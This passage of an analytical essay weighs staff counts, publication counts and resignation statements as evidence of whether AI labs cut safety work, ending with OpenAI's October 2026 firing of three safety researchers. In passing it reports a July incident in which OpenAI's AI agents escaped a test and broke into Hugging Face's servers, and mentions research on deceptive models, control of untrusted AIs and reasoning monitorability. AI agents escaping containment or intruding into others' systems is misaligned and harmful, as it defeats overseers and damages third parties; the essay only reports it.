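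If a team of 30 lost six people a year, and each stayed on the list for nine months after leaving, a count would include four or five people who no longer worked there. Steady departures like these inflate the count but don't distort its trend much. If many people left at once, the trend would be more misleading, because a profile count might barely change for up to a year. Official headcount could lag in the same way if the company includes everyone it still pays.

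### Five people in a team of thirty

Suppose a safety team has 30 people one year and still has 30 the next. An observer counts correctly the first year but misses five people the second, perhaps because they shortened their titles to "member of technical staff". The count falls from 30 to 25, or 17%. If the observer had also wrongly included five people the first year, the count would fall from 35 to 25, or 29%. If the observer had instead missed five people the first year and wrongly included five the second, the count would rise from 25 to 35, or 40%.

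Assuming five mistakes in a team of 30 is not pessimistic, because at the sensitivity Schons and colleagues measured, a classifier would miss about six members, not counting anyone it wrongly included.

The trend is much more accurate if the observer misses the same five people both times. The count is then 25 in both years, which is too low but correctly shows no change. If the team had grown from 30 to 36, the count would go from 25 to 31, and the observer would report growth of 24% instead of 20%. A stable error distorts a trend far less than a changing one, so repeated counts under one fixed rule are usually better than a single careful snapshot for detecting deprioritization.

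A fixed rule for counting safety staff uses the same data source, definition and treatment of vague titles at every date. The observer should save the underlying profiles as well as the totals, so that an improved rule can later be applied to the old data. Epoch AI's daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings already makes it possible to do the same for hiring.

Profiles usually include start and end dates for past jobs, so an observer can use one download to estimate the team's size in earlier years, with the same counting rule for every year. Some people rewrite their old titles or delete their profiles, and estimates for the latest months are unreliable until recent joiners and leavers have updated theirs. The method is still much better than combining a 2025 count by one organisation with a 2026 count by another.

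Repeating the count helps less if the lab changes how it describes jobs between counts. If it renames its safety team or starts calling everyone a member of technical staff, the same rule will measure something different. At a lab with year-long non-competes, two counts six months apart may also miss a large loss entirely. A single count is enough for a question about rough size, such as whether safety staff make up 3% or 30% of a company.

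How far a fall in a repeated count should raise suspicion of a cut depends on how much more often such falls occur at labs that made one. Suppose a drop from 30 to 20 would appear at half of the labs that had cut their safety team and at a tenth of those that had not, where most such drops would come from renamed jobs and reorganisations. Those two rates are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise a 20% suspicion of a cut to about 56%.

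The observer can then look up the ten missing people by name, which job postings don't allow. If most of them now list another safety team at the same lab, the drop probably reflects a reorganisation. If they have moved to the lab's product teams or to other companies, and no one has replaced them, a cut is much more likely.

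## Papers and blog posts as a measure of safety work

A professional profile can show that someone works on safety at a lab, but rarely what they are working on. Papers and blog posts do show this, and they carry dates and authors' names, so an observer can trace the work back several years without having saved anything at the time. However, labs choose what to publish, and they can change that choice without changing the work.

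Four counts of safety publications have appeared since 2024. The first was the IAPS survey of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published in January 2026, relies on the companies' own websites. Another team reviewed every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019.

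| Count | What it covers | Safety items found | Who sorted them, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Papers from three labs, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | People, mostly from titles and abstracts |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178, of which 383 from companies | A language model, from titles and abstracts |
| *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* | 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, up to 2025 | Shares over time only | A language model, from titles |
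| Conference count | 55,794 papers from all institutions, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | A language model, from titles and abstracts |

### What goes into the count

IAPS first counted 61 papers, and its web page still shows that number. The corrected version, finished in September 2024, has 80. Faulty code had wrongly excluded some relevant preprints, which made up nearly a quarter of the corrected total. IAPS sorted the papers into eleven kinds of research. Three had no papers in the first version, but only two had none in the corrected version, so the error had made the labs appear to neglect a kind of research they had published.

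The corrected list still omitted some work. IAPS had searched the companies' websites and looked for preprints with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the labs. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study in the forum post *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy, writing as a member of DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. One of the study's authors explained that both searches had missed most of those papers. He declined to add them because correcting only one company's list would have made the comparison inconsistent.

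Conmy also pointed to DeepMind blog posts that he thought were as substantial as Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", a series of research notes. The count included the notes because Anthropic's website called them papers, but it left out the blog posts. Part of the difference between the two labs' counts therefore came from what each chose to call a paper. A single lab's count could also fall over time if its researchers began writing blog posts instead of papers.

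The definition of safety makes at least as much difference. The largest group in the IAPS list, 31 of the 80 papers, is research on enhancing human feedback, which means training models on people's judgements of their answers. This technique began as a safety method, but it also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Conmy objected that the group included almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned aligning something. Without that group, the three labs would have 49 papers in two and a half years.

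Strauss and colleagues used a wider definition that includes bias, reliability and harms from products already in use. Their main finding was that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas the study treats as high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Someone worried mainly about future models could welcome the same shift.

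An empty category is weak evidence of neglect unless the work is common elsewhere. IAPS found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs, meaning techniques that limit the damage a model can do even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions. But the conference count included only nine papers on control, from all institutions, over almost eight years. Much safety research never goes to a conference, so the field's total is probably far higher. Still, a lab with no control papers up to mid-2024 was not unusual.

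### Who gets credit for a paper

Many safety papers have authors from several institutions, and the rule for crediting them can change a lab's total by more than half. Google DeepMind has 42 papers in the conference count if only the lead organisation gets credit, and 107 if one DeepMind author is enough. It ranks behind MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers (48), and Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46), on the first measure, but well ahead of OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51) on the second.

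The 65-paper difference between DeepMind's two totals comes from projects that someone else led. Lab researchers often advise students and fellows, and the conference count credits papers to fellowship programmes even when a programme appears only in the acknowledgements. A paper that a DeepMind employee supervised through MATS could therefore count as a MATS paper.

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This reduced the number of papers in their sample by about two fifths. The method assumes that all authors contributed equally, which is often untrue, but of these rules it probably best reflects what a lab spent on the research.

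An example shows why the rule matters for detecting a cut. Suppose that each year a safety team leads ten papers, written entirely by its own staff, and advises on ten outside papers, supplying one author in five. The lab then halves the team. The remaining staff lead five papers a year but advise on twenty, because advising takes much less time than running a project.

| Rule | Before the cut | After the cut | Change |
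|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 20 | 25 | up 25% |
| Divided among authors | 12 | 9 | down 25% |
| Lead organisation | 10 | 5 | down 50% |

Counting every paper with at least one author from the lab would suggest that the lab's safety research had grown. Counting only papers for which the lab was the lead organisation gives the right answer here, but it would not detect a cut to advising. If a lab told its researchers to stop working with outsiders, its number of lead papers would stay the same while its overall contribution to safety research fell.

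### The falling safety share at Anthropic

Finke tried to measure how safety's share of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind has changed. He collected the titles and dates of posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016 and Anthropic's since 2021, and of papers in DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He had a Gemini model estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to each company's answers to estimate how likely a publication from any given date was to be about safety.

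The curve rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for DeepMind, and fell for Anthropic in what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that safety research might have kept its share of the work while the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became more vocal.

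Some of this research is hard to identify from its title. Anthropic's alignment researchers have published posts called "Activation Oracles" and "Putting up Bumpers", and a model would probably need prior information about the work to classify them correctly. Rounding each post's probability to yes or no also loses information. If ten posts each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about four probably are, but rounding counts none.

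The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If 60% of its research were about safety, the share in a sample of 17 posts would fall between about 41% and 76% roughly nine times in ten. OpenAI's 59 posts average six a year, so a single post changes its annual share by about 17 percentage points. Fitting a curve across several years reduces this noise, but does little to correct errors that all skew the share in the same direction.

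When Finke posted the study on a forum, a reader pointed out one such error. His program seemed to have read only Anthropic's main research page, but the company's alignment researchers publish many posts only on a separate site. The reader listed about 15 missing items, including a study of lie-detection techniques and the results of a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. A language model had drawn up the list, and one entry covered fellowship announcements, so the list needs checking before anyone adds it to the data. But most of the titles were plainly safety research.

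Finke agreed he would probably have to make a second version. At the end of June 2026 his page still had the original figures, and no corrected version seems to have appeared, so nobody has shown whether Anthropic's decline would remain after the correction.

The effect would depend on when the missing posts came out. Suppose, for illustration, that Finke's 86 Anthropic posts consisted of 20 early ones, 12 of them about safety, and 66 later ones, 26 of them about safety. Safety's share would have fallen from 60% to 39%. Adding 15 safety posts to the later period would raise its share to 51%, and adding 34 would eliminate the decline. The posts on the reader's list seem to date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so including them should make Anthropic's actual decline less steep. Whether the correction would eliminate it depends on how many other posts the program missed.

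Anthropic could have created the separate site because its alignment researchers had more to publish than the main page could hold, or because it wanted to keep the main page for work that interests customers. An observer who treats a company's website as a record of its priorities would need to know which reason was the real one.

### The research that labs keep to themselves

Another reader objected that labs publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so a company's publications are a poor measure of its actual research. Improving the program would not fix this. DeepMind's share is further distorted because the company publishes a great deal of natural science unrelated to Gemini. Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to come out after about six months. The reader answered that labs rarely share research that would improve frontier models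 at all. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies across the industry now keep research private that they might once have shared.

The published share depends on how much of each kind of work a lab releases:

published safety share = published safety projects ÷ all published projects

Suppose a lab has 100 projects, 20 of them in safety, and publishes half of each kind. Safety makes up 10 of its 50 publications, or 20%, which matches its share of the projects. If the lab then becomes secretive and publishes only a tenth of its non-safety projects, safety makes up 10 of 18 publications, or 56%, even though the lab has started no new safety projects.

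The lab could even cut safety research and still appear to improve. If it moved half of its safety projects to other work, it would have 10 in safety and 90 elsewhere. At the new publication rates, safety would account for 5 of 14 publications, so its share of publications would have risen from 20% to 36% even though its share of projects had fallen from 20% to 10%. Something similar could explain part of the rise that Finke found at OpenAI.

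Unpublished research complicates comparisons between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies have more reason than universities to withhold research on other topics, so the difference doesn't show that companies put more of their effort into safety.

A raw count of safety papers would avoid this problem if labs published all their safety research, but they don't, sometimes for good reasons. IAPS points out that a paper on defences against misuse can help people defeat those defences, and that some safety research makes models more capable, so publishing it helps competitors. Publishing interpretability research causes relatively few problems, so a lab that moved staff from interpretability to misuse defences might publish fewer safety papers with the same number of people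 working on safety.

A lab can also tighten its rules for approving publications. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had done so. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the report, in which seven current and former research scientists describe tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models.

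*Gemini Above All*, ITdaily's summary of the same article, says that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. Sherwood News' summary, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, says that it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

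These rules could raise or lower the share of published papers that are about safety. Holding back innovations that help competitors mostly removes capability papers, which raises the share. But safety papers may also be removed when unflattering results are held back, because studies of how a model deceives its users or ignores its instructions expose its weaknesses. The press accounts don't include a count of the safety papers that DeepMind blocked or delayed, so the net effect is unknown.

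Finke adds that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to report more difficulty getting resources or getting permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand. A shortage of resources would itself be deprioritization, but denying researchers permission to publish could make a well-funded team look neglected.

Former OpenAI staff have made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

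Tom Cunningham, who worked on OpenAI's economic research, left in September 2025, frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which cites WIRED's reporting. OpenAI defended its economic research. Cunningham's complaint was about research on AI's economic effects, so it is relevant to safety publications only as evidence of how the company treats inconvenient results in general.

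Kokotajlo's account is more directly relevant. It suggests that the count of papers may mislead even when a company blocks none, because researchers who expect a refusal may choose a topic more likely to be approved from the start. The company would then have no withheld papers to release, and its output might not fall, but it would include less research on the risks that most worry those researchers.

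### Late papers and unequal ones

Publications lag behind the research they report. A project may take months, and the researchers then have to write it up, get approval and sometimes wait for conference review. If the whole process takes nine months, a count of papers made six months after a cut will still mostly reflect the team as it was before the cut. Some of the papers from OpenAI's Superalignment team came out after the company had dissolved the team.

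An embargo can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a team finishes 24 papers a year at an even pace, and from January its company delays half of them by six months. Between January and June, 6 papers come out instead of 12. From July the delayed papers begin to appear, and the rate returns to 12 every six months. The year's total is 18, a fall of 25%, even though the team has done as much work as before. The total recovers the next year, so there is reason to doubt that a one-year fall reflects less work when a lab has just changed its publication rules.

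The items also vary widely in how much work they took. Evan Hubinger's experiments with a deceptive version of Claude are what IAPS calls model organisms of misalignment, a type of research in which researchers build simple examples of misbehaving models and test remedies on them. IAPS found one such paper among its 80. A paper like that might take a large group most of a year, but it would count the same as a short note one person wrote in two weeks. A lab could replace a few ambitious projects with many small ones and appear to have increased its safety research.

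Stein-Perlman called counting papers "crude" because it doesn't measure their quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. But he thought it was the best technique anyone then had for valuing the labs' safety publications, perhaps along with impressions from friends.

Weighting papers by citations, the number of times other papers refer to them, is an improvement, but it has problems too. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack a well-known 2022 paper from OpenAI on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Their total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research was 17,709, so that one paper had nearly three quarters as many citations as everything they recorded. Citations also take years to accumulate, so they are almost useless for detecting a recent cut. Finally, weighting by citations favors research that other people can use,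 including people building more capable models.

Finke suggested weighting by the number of authors instead. This is closer to a measure of staff, especially if the observer counts only authors who work at the lab, but it would still give someone who spent a week on a paper the same weight as someone who spent a year. Counting how many different lab employees appear on at least one safety paper in a year would avoid counting prolific authors several times.

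### When output and investment move apart

Google DeepMind's recent history suggests that a lab's published output can fall while it is adding researchers. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at DeepMind. They thought competitive secrecy and DeepMind's change from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini might explain the drop. Yet DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, according to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff.

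The comparison is rough, because the 27% is an average over several years, so growth could have been slower in 2024, and neither figure separates safety from other research. But someone who used papers to estimate DeepMind's research effort would probably have inferred a cut that didn't happen. The same could easily be true of a safety team whose members move from research to testing new models before release. Much of what they write there is for colleagues, so the lab could hire more of them every year and still publish less.

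Growth in the field can also raise a lab's safety output without any increase in investment, as outside collaboration and secrecy can. The three conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 1.5% to 6.1%. Lab researchers therefore had many more outside projects to join. If a lab doubled its safety papers over those two years, its output would have grown much more slowly than the field's, and some of the increase might have come from other people's projects.

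A fall in safety papers is a fairly weak sign that a lab has cut its safety research. Suppose half of the labs that make a cut publish a third fewer safety papers the following year, while publication delays hide the cut at the rest. Suppose a quarter of labs that make no cut show the same fall, through chance, new approval rules or a move to unpublished work. These rates are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the estimated probability of a cut from 20% to 33%.

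The ratio should be higher if the fall lasts into a second year, since an embargo or a gap between projects is then a less likely explanation. It also depends on the subject of the papers. Labs have relatively little reason to keep interpretability research secret, so if a lab stops publishing it, the most likely explanations are that its researchers have left or that the lab has given them other work. A lab that stops publishing on defences against misuse may just have become more careful about what it tells attackers.

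## Departures of safety staff and what they say on leaving

When a safety team publishes little or nothing, its researchers may have quit. Outsiders notice departures more easily than most changes inside a lab, because people update their profiles, join rivals and sometimes post long explanations. Counting departures can show that a team is losing people, but not why. A resignation letter may explain why and describe conditions inside the company, but it is one person's account, and that person may have reasons to be tactful or angry.

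### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. That August, he told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 were left, as Goldman reported. That is a loss of about 47%.

His definition covered only people trying to ensure that future AGI doesn't cause a catastrophe, and left out the staff who work on the safety of OpenAI's current products. Under a broader definition, the number of safety staff could have held steady or grown.

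Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave the figures, and both were approximate. If each was off by two, the loss could have been anywhere from 10 out of 28 people (36%) to 18 out of 32 (56%). But much of the count can be checked, because Goldman named ten other people who had left, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team. If those ten and Kokotajlo were all among his 30, they account for 11 of the 14 departures.

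In a reply that Fortune added the next day, OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing safe AI systems and called rigorous debate about risk crucial. It neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers, but this means little because the company rarely publishes safety headcounts.

### How many would have left anyway

Some of the 14 would have left in an ordinary year. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published retention rates for people several AI companies had hired over the previous two years. According to Nolan, OpenAI had kept 67% of its hires, Anthropic 80%, Google DeepMind 78% and Meta 64%.

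Turning these figures into yearly attrition requires an assumption about when people joined. If OpenAI had hired all of them two years earlier, it would have lost 33% in two years, or about 18% a year. If it had hired them at an even pace over those two years, the average recruit would have joined only a year earlier, and the same loss would imply about 35% a year. The table gives both calculations, which assume that people leave at a constant rate.

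| Company | Kept, of those hired over two years | Yearly attrition if all joined at the start | Yearly attrition if hiring was even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 35% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 38% |

Kokotajlo described a slow and steady exodus during 2024, so the relevant period is about eight months. The expected number of departures from a group of 30 is then:

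at 18% a year: 30 × (1 − 0.82^(8/12)) ≈ 4

at 35% a year: 30 × (1 − 0.65^(8/12)) ≈ 7.5

OpenAI's AGI safety staff therefore left at about two to four times the rate expected from the company as a whole, which amounts to six to ten extra departures. The higher rate is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI was growing quickly and many of its staff would have been recent hires.

The comparison is inexact because SignalFire measured recent hires, while several of the people who left the safety group had been at OpenAI for years, and long-serving staff may leave at a different rate. SignalFire's two years also overlap only partly with the eight months in question. Still, ordinary attrition alone is unlikely to explain the loss. If each of the 30 had independently had a 25% chance of leaving, as the higher rate implies, the chance of 14 or more departures would be below 1%.

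Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in early 2026. At SignalFire's rates, 13 to 25 of them would leave in a normal year, so a reader who hears about one or two resignations learns almost nothing about whether the team is losing people unusually fast.

### Why people leave together

That one-in-a-hundred figure depends on people deciding independently, and they often don't. When a manager leaves, the people who joined to work with that manager have less reason to stay. A rival may hire several colleagues at once. Staff who joined in the same month may also have shares that vest, or become fully theirs, at the same time.

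A shared shock can lead people to leave around the same time without any agreement among them. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He had begun to worry before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, but he said that episode settled the matter for him. Colleagues who drew the same conclusion from the same events would have left within months of each other.

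Clusters of departures can also be unrelated to safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had recruited 20 people from the company before she announced her own start-up in February 2025, according to Reuters reporting that Nolan cites.

An artificial example shows how much this matters. If a team of 30 consists of six groups of five, and each group has a 25% chance of leaving together, independently of the other groups, the expected number of departures is still 7.5. But the team now loses at least 14 people whenever three or more groups leave, which has about a 17% chance of happening. A loss that would be very surprising if each person decided independently becomes fairly unremarkable.

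For that reason, an observer should look for what caused the cluster of departures. If several researchers leave after the company refuses them compute, the departures are good evidence of a cut. If they leave because a former colleague has raised a lot of money, the departures mainly show that they had an attractive alternative. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, so a safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is doing what many other employees have done.

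### Counting the replacements

Kokotajlo's 16 were the people who remained from the original 30, so the figure leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime. If the company had recruited ten AGI safety researchers over the same months, the group would have had 26 members and would have shrunk by 13% instead of 47%. The new people might have been less experienced, so the group could still have lost expertise despite the smaller drop in headcount.

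The forum estimate of 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI in 2025 is close to Kokotajlo's 16, which could mean that the company replaced few of those who left. This is weak evidence, because the forum estimate was rough and used a different definition.

Internal moves complicate the count further. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

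If a company doesn't replace the safety staff who leave, their departures are a form of deprioritization, even if it wanted everyone to stay. It is still unclear whether the company also cut the team's compute or authority, and whether it tried to rebuild the team.

A company can also shrink a safety team without protest resignations or an unusual number of departures, by not replacing people who leave. At the OpenAI attrition rates in the table, a team of 30 that stopped hiring would have about 20 to 25 people after a year. An observer can detect this only by comparing departures with arrivals, using the dated profiles described earlier.

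### Four kinds of reason

Departing staff may say that their team lacked resources, that the company was heading in the wrong direction, that AI in general is dangerous, or that they want to do something else. Only claims about resources bear directly on how much a company invests in safety. A researcher can think a company reckless even while its safety team is growing, and someone who leaves an under-resourced team for family reasons may not mention the shortage. Journalists rarely keep this distinction in headlines, as three well-known statements show.

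Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described advising the company's executives and board on their readiness for AGI as "essentially my dream job". According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he left because he objected to growing restrictions on what he could publish and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he didn't work for an AI company.

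Two of his remarks relate more directly to resources. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, he had not had time to work on several important research topics. His team may have been too small, or advising executives may simply have taken up his time. He also wrote that AI companies cut corners in several areas, including investment in preventing catastrophic risks. He was well placed to judge this, but he was writing about the industry and gave no figures for OpenAI.

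Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and he still encouraged people to work there. His statement does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had neglected safety, because a lab could double its safety spending and still be unready if the problem is hard enough.

Mrinank Sharma, who had joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026. In his letter, he warned that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He wanted work that better reflected his values. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reported that he also praised Anthropic and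 planned to study poetry.

Press accounts gave different reasons for his departure. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* attributed it partly to conflicts with the organisation's values, which suggests a dispute over direction. The other version, that he wanted a life closer to his own values, is more personal. Neither version contains a claim that his team lacked staff or compute.

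According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma's letter also listed work he had finished, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The finished projects show that he had some resources, but not whether he had enough or whether his successor would have as much. The resignation is close to neutral as evidence about Anthropic's investment in safety.

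Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as a pretraining researcher, who worked on the first and largest stage of training a model. Because he was not safety staff, his departure should not count towards safety attrition at either company.

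His statement mostly expressed alarm about AI and disagreement with the race to build it. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, quotes his thread at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the labs could agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

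None of this describes a safety budget. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared what pressure would lead to later. Taken alone, that remark is only slight evidence against a cut at Anthropic, because Coxon had been there for four months, in a different part of the company, and might not have known if a safety team had lost compute.

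### What shapes the testimony

Former employees face several pressures when they describe a lab, some of which make it look better than it is and others worse.

For years, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from speaking openly about the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the terms from its exit agreements and released most former employees from them.

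The absence of complaints from people who left OpenAI before then is therefore weak evidence that they had none. The terms also distort comparisons over time, because withdrawing them could have sharply increased the number of critical statements even if OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams had not changed. Kokotajlo gave his figures to Fortune three months after the withdrawal.

Equity has a similar effect without a contract, because a former employee who still owns shares loses money if criticism lowers their value. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held OpenAI shares, which gave him a reason not to criticise that company, yet he criticised both. This makes it more likely that he was sincere, though it doesn't make him better informed about how either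 company divided its compute.

Equity can also reduce departures. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to stop them joining Sutskever's new company. People who stay for that much money may be as unhappy as those who leave, so a low departure rate at a generous employer is weaker evidence of contentment than it would be elsewhere.

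A departing employee's next job can make them more or less critical of their old employer. People who join a rival have a reason to flatter it when they explain the move, so one would expect Leike, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, to stress whatever made Anthropic look better. His criticism may still be true, since people also choose a new employer because of what they disliked about the old one. Someone who leaves for independent research may instead need the old employer's goodwill. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, compute credits and early access to models, and he had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. He had also shown drafts of his post to several people, including Altman. For both reasons, he may have softened his criticism of OpenAI in particular.

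Staff who stay are the largest group, and outsiders hear least from them. Public statements will exaggerate discontent if satisfied staff stay and say nothing, and understate it if dissatisfied staff stay and keep quiet to protect their jobs. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and this may differ between labs.

Some current employees have also spoken publicly. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also backed some of Coxon's claims, according to Fortune (2026). Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, said she was one of 1,386 people to sign a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees, in a post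 that thezvi quotes. These statements are also about danger and direction. Even staff who will say in public that AI might kill everyone have said very little about how many chips their team gets, perhaps because that information is confidential.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Wang, a programme manager, lost her job soon afterwards. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her and two other members of its safety team, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Both researchers had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing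 of safety team members*.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. They each reported being given a different explanation. Korbak said managers told him verbally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni said he had heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean he was being accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported.

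On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and that its communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to support open discussion with other safety researchers, set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. They also asked it to preserve monitorability, by which they meant people's ability to follow what a model is doing, largely by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

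OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement.

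Later that month, the Wall Street Journal published a longer account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It traces the inquiry to a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site, about a technique that made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder to follow. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. The company dismissed the three a week later. Greenblatt denied being the source of the leak, and the three said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. OpenAI replied that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the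 only reason for the dismissals.

Some facts favour OpenAI's account. A leak about model design would matter to any lab. Anthropic agreed that October to give METR staff access similar to its own employees', but still excluded model architectures from what its staff should share. Disappearing messages also make it impossible to check afterwards what someone sent.

The researchers' account has support too. All three had publicly criticised or questioned the direction of AI development, two had argued for keeping models monitorable, and OpenAI has not identified any document or fact that they disclosed. Even Balesni allowed for an innocent explanation, saying part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation" combined with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Without the evidence from OpenAI's inquiry,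 an outsider can't tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They set a deadline of 13 November.

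### Investment and freedom to speak

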